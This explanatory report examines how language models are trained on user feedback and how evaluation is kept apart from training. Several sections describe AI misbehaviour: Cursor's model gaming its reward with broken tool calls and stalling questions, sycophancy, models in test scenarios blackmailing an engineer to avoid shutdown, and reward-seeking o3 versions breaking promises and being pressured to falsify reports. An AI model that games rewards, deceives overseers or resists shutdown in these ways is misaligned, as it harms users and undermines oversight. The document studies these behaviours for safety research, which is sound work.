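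Selecting a version this way is also a form of optimisation. Engineers built many versions, kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and picked the one that stood out in the A/B test. This is like best-of-n sampling, except that it selects among whole models instead of answers. A company that never trained on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings could still end up with a more flattering model if it kept releasing whichever version users liked most.

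*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) attributes the failure to ordinary over-optimisation of a reward model that probably predicted users' clicks. Lambert rejects the theory that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose, and reports that the people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies aren't trying to increase retention. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that ChatGPT's managers tracked how many users returned each day or week. Both can be true, because the people who choose a reward may have different goals from the people who choose which version to release.

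The flattery may have begun before the model was trained on user feedback. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through every saved stage of several fully open training pipelines and found that it arises mainly in pre-training, when a model learns to predict ordinary text, and in supervised fine-tuning. This is compatible with OpenAI's explanation, because rewarding users' approval could amplify a tendency the model already had, and because the open pipelines couldn't include ChatGPT's private click data.

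After the withdrawal, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B results looked good. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version it restored, from late March, was one of the last couple of updates, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

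Meta has published much more detail about training on users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight by April 2025. Each version started from Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and learned from data that included conversations with earlier versions.

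Meta's goal was engagement, which it measured in week-long A/B tests. If $\bar Y_i$ is the share of the test's periods in which user $i$ was active, $S_i$ is that user's total engagement, and $A_i$ is 1 if the user engaged at all and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar Y_i, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

Neither measure is enough alone. Suppose five users send ten messages each and five others send two each, so depth is 6. If the five light users leave, depth rises to 10 even though the product has lost half its users, a loss that breadth would reveal. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch improved both measures, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

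The main reward came from a model of trained annotators' preferences. Meta also trained models to predict how users would react, for instance whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes or click thumbs-up. The thumbs data had several biases:

- Users often skipped the thumbs-up when the model asked a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so a model that predicted thumbs favoured long answers over questions.
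- They tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Nie and colleagues connect this to the sycophancy in GPT-4o.
- The proportion of positive clicks varied by activity, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could score well by recognising the activity and ignoring the quality of the answer.
- The predictions depended too much on the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

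Nie and colleagues concluded that models predicting thumbs-up and continued conversation were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They used their predictions only as additional scores for choosing answers in rejection sampling. The policy can exploit such a score less, because the score can only favour answers that existing models have already written.

Removing a bias from the reward doesn't always remove it from the model. Meta deleted all emojis from the text its reward model scored, so emojis could no longer raise the score. The model being trained still went from an average of 0.2 emojis per answer to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because it copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. So the team also started cleaning the conversations it used as prompts.

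### Version 12

Version 12 is a clear case of over-optimisation in a real product. To track progress, Meta measured how often a reward model preferred the new version's answer to the previous version's for the same prompt. For successful versions, this win rate was usually between 50% and 65%. For version 12, it was 70.7% on user traffic but 43.7% on internal traffic, the conversations that Meta's testers and contractors had with the model. In the A/B test, breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%.

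The gap between the two win rates could have warned developers before any user tried the model. Nie and colleagues interpret it as overfitting to the user traffic they had trained the reward model on. Emoji use also spiked in versions 11 and 12, which they think made the characters seem less authentic.

Meta now keeps reward-model win rates below 65% and aims for about 60%. It also treats a large gap between the user and internal figures as a warning sign. Versions 13 to 15 followed these rules and engagement improved again, with version 14 gaining 8.8% in breadth and 11.2% in depth. But the team also changed its annotation guidelines and data after version 12, so the 65% limit may not have caused the recovery. The limit is based on a single failure in one product, so other companies would have to work out their own.

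The reward model also needed new data as the product changed. A version trained on annotators' comparisons up to mid-November 2024 predicted 62% of the choices in a late-December batch when annotators judged existing conversations, and 55% when they chatted with the characters themselves. Adding the new batch to the training data raised these figures to 74% and 67%. Newer prompts also helped, as a model trained on prompts from the latest version's conversations had 10.6% more engagement depth than one trained from the same checkpoint on older prompts.

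### Engagement and benefit

Meta's A/B test detected the failure of version 12 because it measured something the reward model hadn't predicted correctly. It couldn't have detected that a version was bad for people if they used it more. The shop has a simpler form of this problem. If the assistant takes five messages to answer a question about returns, engagement depth is higher than if it answers in one message and the customer leaves.

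Engagement carries some information about value. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Return visits often do show this, and for characters built partly for entertainment, making users want to continue is close to the product's purpose. Meta's later versions also followed instructions better and refused fewer reasonable requests.

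But people can use a product heavily without benefiting from it. In a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, 981 people used ChatGPT daily, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People who were already lonely or distressed may have used it more, so the study doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm. Even so, a rise in usage can't count as evidence of users' well-being.

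Approval has the same weakness. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations for signs that an AI system might be undermining the user's judgement or control. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall. The pattern held for every type of risk the study considered. Users gave these ratings at the time of the conversation, and some may have felt differently later.

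Users can give better signals when they can test the result. A programmer who runs an edit and keeps it, for example, has at least had the chance to see it fail. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model on programmers' responses. According to a summary by the developer news site daily.dev, Cursor can release a new version every five hours. In one round of improvements, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

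Cursor's model still learned to exploit the signal. It avoided negative rewards by making broken tool calls (invalid requests to other software), and it put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. Meta's thumbs data, by contrast, was biased against clarifying questions. The difference probably comes from how each reward treated unfinished tasks, so developers can't assume that a fix for one product will work for another.

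### Are comments in a conversation useful for training?

Users often explain what they dislike without being asked. For example, a customer may write, "That's not what your website says." Whether such comments can improve a model is disputed.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M came from Chatbot Arena, where people mainly test models, and WildChat came from people who used a free chatbot for their own tasks. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. More than half of those messages were feedback, and most of the feedback was negative.

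Praise was a poor guide to quality. The prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of these prompts came from users who were trying to jailbreak the model and praised it for complying. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would also reward some of these jailbreaks.

The researchers therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than those in most of the conversations, rewrite each answer that users had complained about in two ways. One rewrite was based on the original question alone, and the other was also based on the first answer and the complaint. A reward model then compared the two. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, it preferred the rewrite based on the complaint 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, and 19% of the time when it wasn't.

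Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 rewrites of each kind. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and on 500 longer and more detailed requests from WildBench. Higher scores are better on both:

| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, without → with complaints | WildBench, without → with complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS-Chat-1M | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
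| Mistral, LMSYS-Chat-1M | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results on MT-Bench in three of the four cases and worsened them on WildBench in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already specific, and that training a model to guess unspoken wishes may teach it to follow explicit instructions less closely.

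Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) that user feedback is useful but that the usual evaluations fail to detect the improvement it brings. They first had a model introduce errors into good answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about code, mathematics and logic, so that they knew the correct fixes. The model damaged each answer in four ways, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential detail, and wrote a simulated user comment explaining how to fix each error.

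Two models, the larger Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised the 2,000 damaged answers with and without the comments. The researchers repeated the procedure with 1,000 real comments from public conversations. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the comment and judged whether each revision had addressed it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also compared the revisions directly, without seeing the comment. The last column below covers only the cases where the revision with the comment had fixed the problem and the other had not, so a reliable judge should have picked it every time:

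| Type of comment | Revising model | Fixed without comment | Fixed with comment | Judge picked the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Larger | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Simulated | Smaller | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Real | Larger | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real | Smaller | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The judge could also declare a tie, so 34% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. But with simulated comments the errors were known, and the judge still did not choose the larger model's corrected answer in nearly half of these cases. The same kind of judge picked an original answer over its damaged copy at least 96% of the time. The two revisions differed in many other ways, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the judge favored changes of style.

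They also found that a model is worse at judging errors it can't fix by itself. Gemini 3 Flash picked the smaller model's corrected answer 88% of the time when Gemini could fix the error without a user's comment, and 72% of the time when it needed the comment. A user's comment may thus contain information that neither the policy nor a similar judge has. Even telling the smaller model only that something was wrong raised its success rate from 49% to about 60%.

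The results for real comments are much less certain. A person and the automatic check judged whether a problem had been fixed, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.81 for simulated comments but only 0.24 for real ones. Selecting cases where the automatic check passed one revision and failed the other makes the labels less reliable, because it also selects cases where the check was wrong about one of them. So the 34% and 54% may partly reflect errors in the labels. The researchers also had no human check on the direct comparisons, because the long, technical answers were too hard for people to judge reliably.

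The two studies also used different comments. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan hasn't found a fault in the first answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed comments like this, and their filter kept only 48% of the real feedback. Liu and colleagues didn't separate such comments from complaints, so some of their rewrites may have taught the model to add things nobody had requested, which would fit the decline on WildBench.

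Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model either. They showed that a comment helps repair the answer it refers to, while Liu and colleagues tested whether many such repairs improve answers to new questions. The poor WildBench scores could come from a biased judge, a worse model or both. Training on filtered comments and testing on tasks with checkable answers would help separate these explanations.

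### Learning from the next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, propose a method that doesn't need a rewrite or a judge. It relies on the model's ability to understand a complaint once it has read it. After the user replies, the training program computes the probability of each token in the model's original answer twice, with and without the user's reply in the prompt. The difference in log-probability is that token's advantage:

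$$A_i = \log p_i^{\text{with reply}} - \log p_i^{\text{without reply}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for the $i$-th token of its answer. Suppose the assistant promised a refund within 60 days and the customer replied, "Your website says 14." If reading the reply lowers the model's probability for "60" from 10% to 1%, that token has an advantage of −2.3. The polite words around it hardly change in probability, so training has little effect on them. This is more precise than a thumbs-down, which lowers the probability of the whole answer. The method is called self-distillation because the model learns to imitate how it behaves once it has read the reply.

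The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that another team had selected because they contained feedback, and then on 14,000 random ones:

| Benchmark | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
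| MMLU-Pro | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The selected conversations improved every score modestly. IFEval and MMLU-Pro have checkable answers, so their gains of about one point each don't depend on a judge model's ratings. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but lost about 1 on the hard prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning on the logged answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains didn't come from copying those answers.

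The method can also adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat its original version more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions. When the user's taste reversed after 250 interactions, the model changed its answers to match. Another language model played the user and judged the answers, so real people may be harder to satisfy.

Such quick adaptation is also risky. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. The method also depends on what the user knows. If a customer answers the invented refund with "Wonderful, thank you!", nothing in the reply indicates that the number 60 is wrong, and the model may even become more likely to produce it.

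### What happens over months

Most of these experiments involve one or a few rounds of training, but a product could keep learning from its users indefinitely. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated this with small Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained every night on the attempts that a chosen judge had accepted as successes. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulated deployments, which lasted up to a year.

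Most of the experiments took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a product that matches a request. When the model learned from attempts selected using the benchmark's score, its average test score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed near there. When the model judged its own attempts after reading the user's reaction, it improved at first and then declined. In five year-long runs of this kind, the average score peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to its starting level by day 14 and ended at 5.

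Kongsilp then tried a separate model that read only the request and the user's reaction. It stayed fixed during each deployment, so the policy could not influence the model that judged it. For realism, some simulated users gave up politely. One user, for whom the policy had bought nothing, wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!", and the judging model gave that reaction full marks. In three of five deployments, the policy trained on one to three such failures on the first night, fell to scores between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered.

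An improved version first checked whether the user's reaction clearly judged the result, and ignored the reaction if it didn't. On recorded reactions, it mistook polite complaints and users giving up for success 1.0% of the time, down from 15.8%. Four of its five deployments scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 achieved with the true outcome. The fifth had collapsed after learning from one reaction on its first night, in which the user politely gave up.

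The four good deployments then got worse, falling to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although only 2% to 10% of the attempts they had learned from were failures. Clear approval was rare, so they learned from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 when attempts were selected by their true outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this scarcity caused the decline. Some earlier deployments had kept their gains for two weeks while learning from even fewer attempts, and nobody has yet tested a model that learns from two correct attempts a day selected by their true outcome.

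A second benchmark, τ²-bench, was closer to the shop's situation. In it, a model handles customer-service requests by changing records in a database that the customer can't see. The improved reader correctly recognised sincere thanks, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. One customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights and thanked it warmly, although the agent hadn't completed the task. Over 30 days, the larger model's average success rate fell from 23% to 4%.

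On the same benchmark, the larger model's overall success rate fell from 23% to 13% even when it learned only from successes verified against the database. About three quarters of those successes came from airline tasks. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its score on telephone support, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. With three deployments per condition and small tests, only the larger changes are reliable.

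Across 97 of the 14-day WebShop deployments, those that learned from a larger share of failures ended with lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night gives a cleaner comparison, since every model starts at about the same level. Among 20 deployments that used a reading model, seven learned from a failure that night. Six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or below, while none of the other 13 scored that low at the end.

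These experiments used very small models and simulated users, some of whom Kongsilp designed. The WebShop results also concern a narrow skill. Before training, the model completed a purchase in only 19% of tests. Successful training raised this to 99% but didn't improve the match between products and requests, so the model had mostly learned to press the buy button. A large model with broader skills might not collapse after one bad night of training, and companies that test each version before release could catch such a collapse. A bigger model wouldn't solve the problem of the unseen database, though, because the customer's thanks contain no information about whether the task succeeded.

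Kongsilp suggests trusting a reaction only when the user could check the result, and learning from later actions such as returns and cancellations, which politeness doesn't affect. For the shop, the useful signal about the 60-day refund would come weeks after the thumbs-up, when the customer tries to return the item and staff refuse it.

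## How is evaluation against ground truth kept out of training, and how does the separation fail?

When staff refuse a customer's 60-day refund, the shop has evidence that its assistant gave a wrong answer. If the developers use that evidence for both training and testing, a better score may only show that the assistant has learned the test cases. A held-out evaluation therefore relies on inputs, labels and results that nobody uses to train the model or choose between its versions.

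Developers can hide the test file from the training program fairly easily, but information about the test can still reach the model through copies of the questions or through the developers' own decisions. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would with customers.

### What can serve as ground truth

The best available standard depends on the task:

| Task | Ground truth | Main weakness |
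|---|---|---|
| Stating the returns terms | The shop's written policy | It may be unclear or out of date |
| Solving a maths problem or repairing a program | A checked answer, or tests that run the program | The answer or the tests may be wrong |
| Cancelling an order | Whether the order was in fact cancelled | The outcome may take weeks to appear |
| Deciding whether a fault entitles the customer to a refund | A panel of experts who read the whole file | Experts are expensive and sometimes disagree |

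Developers have to check the standard as well as the model. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems, and a solution counts as correct if it passes the problem's tests. OpenAI published the set in 2024, but its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends a different benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI audited 27.6% of the set, concentrating on problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, about a sixth of the whole set, had tests that rejected working solutions, so some of the apparent failures were probably correct programs.

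When a quality has no ground truth, such as whether an apology sounds sincere, developers can still test it with different, better-informed judges than the ones who provided the training feedback. If the assistant learned from customers' clicks, experienced service staff could judge the test answers using the written terms and the customer's order history, without knowing which version wrote each answer. The assistant then gets no credit for having learned the customers' tastes, and the staff can catch errors that the customers had no way to see.

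Wen and colleagues could detect that approval rose but accuracy did not, because their correct answers came from people who had more time than the evaluators. In Ye and Benton's work, the same expert model guided the training and measured the result, so its scores could not reveal errors that the model missed.

### A sound arrangement for the shop

Suppose the shop has kept a year of customers' questions. The developers train on those from January to June. They build a tuning set of 500 from July's questions and can use it as often as they like, for example to choose the strength of the KL penalty or decide when to stop training. A final set of 500 comes from the questions from August onwards. Someone outside the team keeps this set and opens it only after the developers have settled on one version and written down the score it needs for release.

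| What to separate | Used in training | Used in the final test | What the separation prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Questions from one group of customers | Questions from other customers | Credit for remembered answers |
| Raters | Customers and annotators | Returns staff who look up the terms | Mistakes shared by the training raters passing as correct |
| Graders | A reward model or judge model | A program that checks the terms, and staff | Credit for exploiting the training grader |
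| Time | January to June | August onwards | Old logs hiding a failure to cope with new conditions |

A random split doesn't fully separate the inputs. "Can I return an opened item?" could land in the training data and "I've opened it, can it go back?" in the final set. The developers should first group questions with the same meaning, then keep each group on one side of the split. But common questions come up every month, so a test without them would not represent what customers ask. One solution is to include them and report accuracy separately for familiar and unfamiliar questions.

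New test questions help little if the judge model used in training also grades the answers. Suppose 5% of answers still quote a made-up clause after training, and the judge misses four out of five of them. A final test with the same judge would show an error rate of 1%, while staff who checked the quotes against the written terms would find 5%. A different judge model is better, but it may share some of the first one's errors.

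The separation in time matters when the correct answers change. If the shop extends its returns period from 14 to 30 days in August, an assistant that learned from earlier conversations may still say 14. A test built from June's questions and terms would mark that answer correct.

### Test items leak into training data

Test questions can enter the training data by accident. Developers may scrape the test file from the web, or scrape blog posts and teaching materials that work through its questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also lists fine-tuning sets that contain similar questions and answers, and developers who add test items on purpose to climb a leaderboard. Deleting exact copies doesn't solve the problem. According to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), paraphrases, fragments of solutions and synthetic data can remain and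 still point to the right answer.

If an assistant learns from its users' conversations, testers who type the final evaluation questions into the live version can put those questions into the training data. The logs record the questions and any corrections the testers make, and the next round of training uses those logs. Testers therefore need a separate copy of the assistant whose conversations are never used for training.

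Leaks are common in current models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested base models on 20 benchmarks and found that some could reproduce complete questions and reference answers that were not in their input. This is a particular problem for feedback research, because researchers usually start from a public base model. If that model already contains the answers, feedback training may raise its score by making it recall them more readily, without teaching it anything new.

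When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. This correction can underestimate a model's accuracy, since the model might have solved some of the leaked questions without the leak. Suppose 100 of 500 questions have leaked, and a model answers all 100 correctly along with 340 of the other 400. Its raw score is 88%, and without credit for the leaked questions it is 68%. It scores 85% on the 400 questions that did not leak, which is the best estimate of its accuracy on new questions if the leaked questions are as hard as the others.

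### Choosing the best of 20 equal models

A test can become unreliable even if no model ever trains on it. Suppose the developers build 20 versions of the assistant, each of which answers exactly 90% of customers' questions correctly. They test every version on 500 questions and keep the one with the highest score. Luck alone gives these scores a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{500}} \approx 1.3 \text{ percentage points}$$

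The highest of 20 independent scores lies about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, so the winner will typically score about 92.4%. Its error rate seems to have fallen by almost a quarter, from 10% to 7.6%, but customers will notice no improvement. The winner would typically score 91.5% with 5 versions and 93.2% with 100.

Real versions of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, so their scores rise and fall together and the inflation is smaller. They also differ in quality, so the version with the highest score is probably better than average. Selection is therefore a sensible way to find a good version, and OpenAI used it to pick a GPT-4o update by A/B test. But the winning score still overstates how good that version is, so the developers have to test it again on questions they didn't use to choose it.

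The inflation can be much larger when each result influences the next decision. In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and one of two labels, chosen at random with equal probability. No method can predict such labels more than 50% of the time.

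A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those that also correlated in the same direction in the held-out data, and combined them into a classifier. With 500 attributes, the classifier scored over 63% on the held-out data but still only 50% on fresh data. Each attribute's correlation with the label was tiny and had arisen by chance, but the analyst had used the held-out data to pick hundreds of these correlations that all pointed the same way.

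Hardt (2015), one of the team, warns in a blog post on the same work that a company's internal benchmark can become unreliable in this way. Developers who repeatedly change a setting, check the score and keep the change only if the score rises eventually fit the model to the test by hand.

### A test that reveals less

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which gives the analyst only indirect access to the held-out data. It computes the same measure on the training data and the held-out data, then compares the two results. If they are close, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out result with a little random noise. It also adds noise to the threshold so that the analyst can't work out the held-out result by testing where the threshold lies.

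The shop could use its tuning set in place of the training data, with a threshold of 4 percentage points. If one version scored 94% on the tuning set and 92% on the hidden set, the program would usually report 94%. If another version scored 94% and 85%, the program would report roughly 85%, and the developers would learn that they had overfitted the tuning set.

With Thresholdout, the same experiment no longer produced a misleading score of 63%. When the researchers made 20 attributes slightly informative, the analyst could still find a useful classifier. In theory, Thresholdout can detect a limited number of overfitted results before the held-out data is no longer reliable. This limit grows with the square of the number of held-out examples, so doubling the data allows about four times as many.

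This protection makes reported scores less precise. A score can be wrong by about the size of the threshold, and the shop may well care about the difference between 90% and 94%. Thresholdout also assumes that the held-out questions represent what customers will ask, and it can't help if those questions have leaked into the training data. For a small team with a few hundred questions, it is simpler to set aside a final test set and rarely use it.

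### Chatbot Arena

Public leaderboards give companies a strong reason to choose the version of a model that scores best on the test. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Chatbot Arena had allowed some companies to test many versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4.

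The researchers tested what a company could gain by submitting several models and publishing only the highest score. They submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. A company would have gained several places each time.

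In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the site's operators reply that the identical copies' scores agree within their margins of error, which were about 20 points either way. That is true, but selecting the highest score favours models that scored too high by chance. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, the best of 27 equal models would score about 20 points too high. The operators estimate the effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. They also point out that it shrinks towards zero as the site collects more votes after a release.

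Enough new votes remove the inflation that luck adds to a model's score. If half of the model's votes come from the private test that selected it and half come later, about half of the inflation remains. LMArena said that if a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Excluding the votes that the company used for selection would be better, since those votes serve as a tuning set.

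An earlier reply stressed that the site publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this misses the main point, because companies can test dozens of versions before deciding which one to release.

More votes also can't correct a model that the developers have fitted to the voters' tastes. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of the training data that came from Chatbot Arena. They tested the results on Arena-Hard, whose requests come from the site, and on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects:

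| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena objects that a judge model, not human voters, decided the Arena-Hard results, so the experiment doesn't measure what would happen on the site. The Arena-Hard gain may still reflect real improvement at the kind of request people type into a chatbot, even though the MMLU scores stayed flat. The flat scores show that a large gain on one test need not carry over to another.

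Questions from live users aren't always new, either. Of the December 2024 prompts that Singh and colleagues received, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, so a company that collects more of the site's data can prepare better for next month's test. Several members of the team worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, but in its reply LMArena disputes the size and meaning of the effects more than the existence of private testing.

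*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find a model's outputs. This fits the earlier finding that Chatbot Arena voters often favour answers that endorse a mistaken moral claim. For the shop, a high leaderboard rank would be weak evidence that a model states the returns terms correctly.

### Training on cases like the test

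Developers may be tempted to fix a failure by training on hundreds of examples written to resemble the failed test. This often raises the score without copying any test item, but Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that the improvement may not extend beyond the test.

Their test used fictional scenarios that give a model a reason to do harm, for example by blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 acted harmfully 22% of the time. Anthropic had finished the model's pre-training before it published the blackmail scenario, so the model could not have learned about that scenario from the web.

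The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tuned the model on answers that resisted the temptation. They also tried a different kind of example, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice:

| Training examples | Size (tokens) | Harmful choices in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
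| Resisting them, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising users on dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two rows show equally good results on this test, but training on scenarios like the test did not reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a broader range of situations. The model trained on the advice examples did best on an older version of those audits, even though its training data was much smaller and looked much less like the test.

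The same thing happened in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on scenarios like the test, and its rate of blackmail was close to zero. But in situations far from its training examples, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods. Kutasov and colleagues call it risky to train on cases like those in the test, because this makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

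The separate audits were also necessary because the team had tried many datasets against the original scenarios. This had turned the scenarios into a tuning set, so the best result on them could have been partly due to selection. The audits, too, cover a limited set of situations.

The shop could make a similar mistake. If its test has 50 questions about opened items, the developers could train the assistant on 500 rewordings of those questions and bring the test score close to 100%, but the assistant might still invent rules about gift cards as often as before.

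### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A model can do well on a test for a reason that no longer applies afterwards. One such reason is reward-seeking, which is behaviour that depends on the model's estimate of what its grader prefers. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model acts like one that follows its developers' wishes whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

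In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research found a way to separate the two. They made two copies of a model, gave the copies opposite beliefs about the grader, and compared how they behaved.

The researchers taught each copy the grader's preference by fine-tuning it on fictional documents such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. Stating the preference in the prompt would not have worked well, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test. For each preference, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents describing a world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to programs that use single quotation marks. The documents described what the grader rewarded but not how any model responded, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

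A belief about the grader isn't enough by itself. A model that learns that the grader likes single quotation marks may conclude that users like them too, and use them to please the users. The researchers therefore put the grader in conflict with someone else, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. One copy learned that the grader preferred a feature $f$ and the other party $D$ preferred its opposite. The second copy learned the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies showed the feature is the grader gap:

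$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $G_f$ means that the grader prefers $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that the other party prefers the opposite of $f$. The gap is zero for a model that ignores both parties, positive for one that follows the grader, and negative for one that follows the other party.

The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive points in a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its capabilities. None had received safety training. The first experiments used three harmless choices of programming style and included fictional EU regulations as another party, one the model had little reason to care about. On average over 14 programming tests, the grader gap against every other party grew from the early versions to the late ones, while the gaps between the other parties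 changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and the results were mixed on the other two.

The team then replaced programming style with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, but it can complete its task only by using that tool. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other copy learned the opposite:

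| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty | Grader gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

In a second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, the gap was again small early in training and large late in training. In a transcript the researchers picked as an example, the version from late in training recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would run the tests, made the promise and then broke it.

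### How far to trust the measurement

The method would be uninformative if it always identified the grader, so Højmark and colleagues tested it on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained one copy to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please. On the three other tests, the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that copy, since the original model already favoured the grader.

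They also tested models that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had independently trained with rewards they could earn by tampering with the tests. The average grader gap for one choice of programming style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had also judged that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat more thoroughly.

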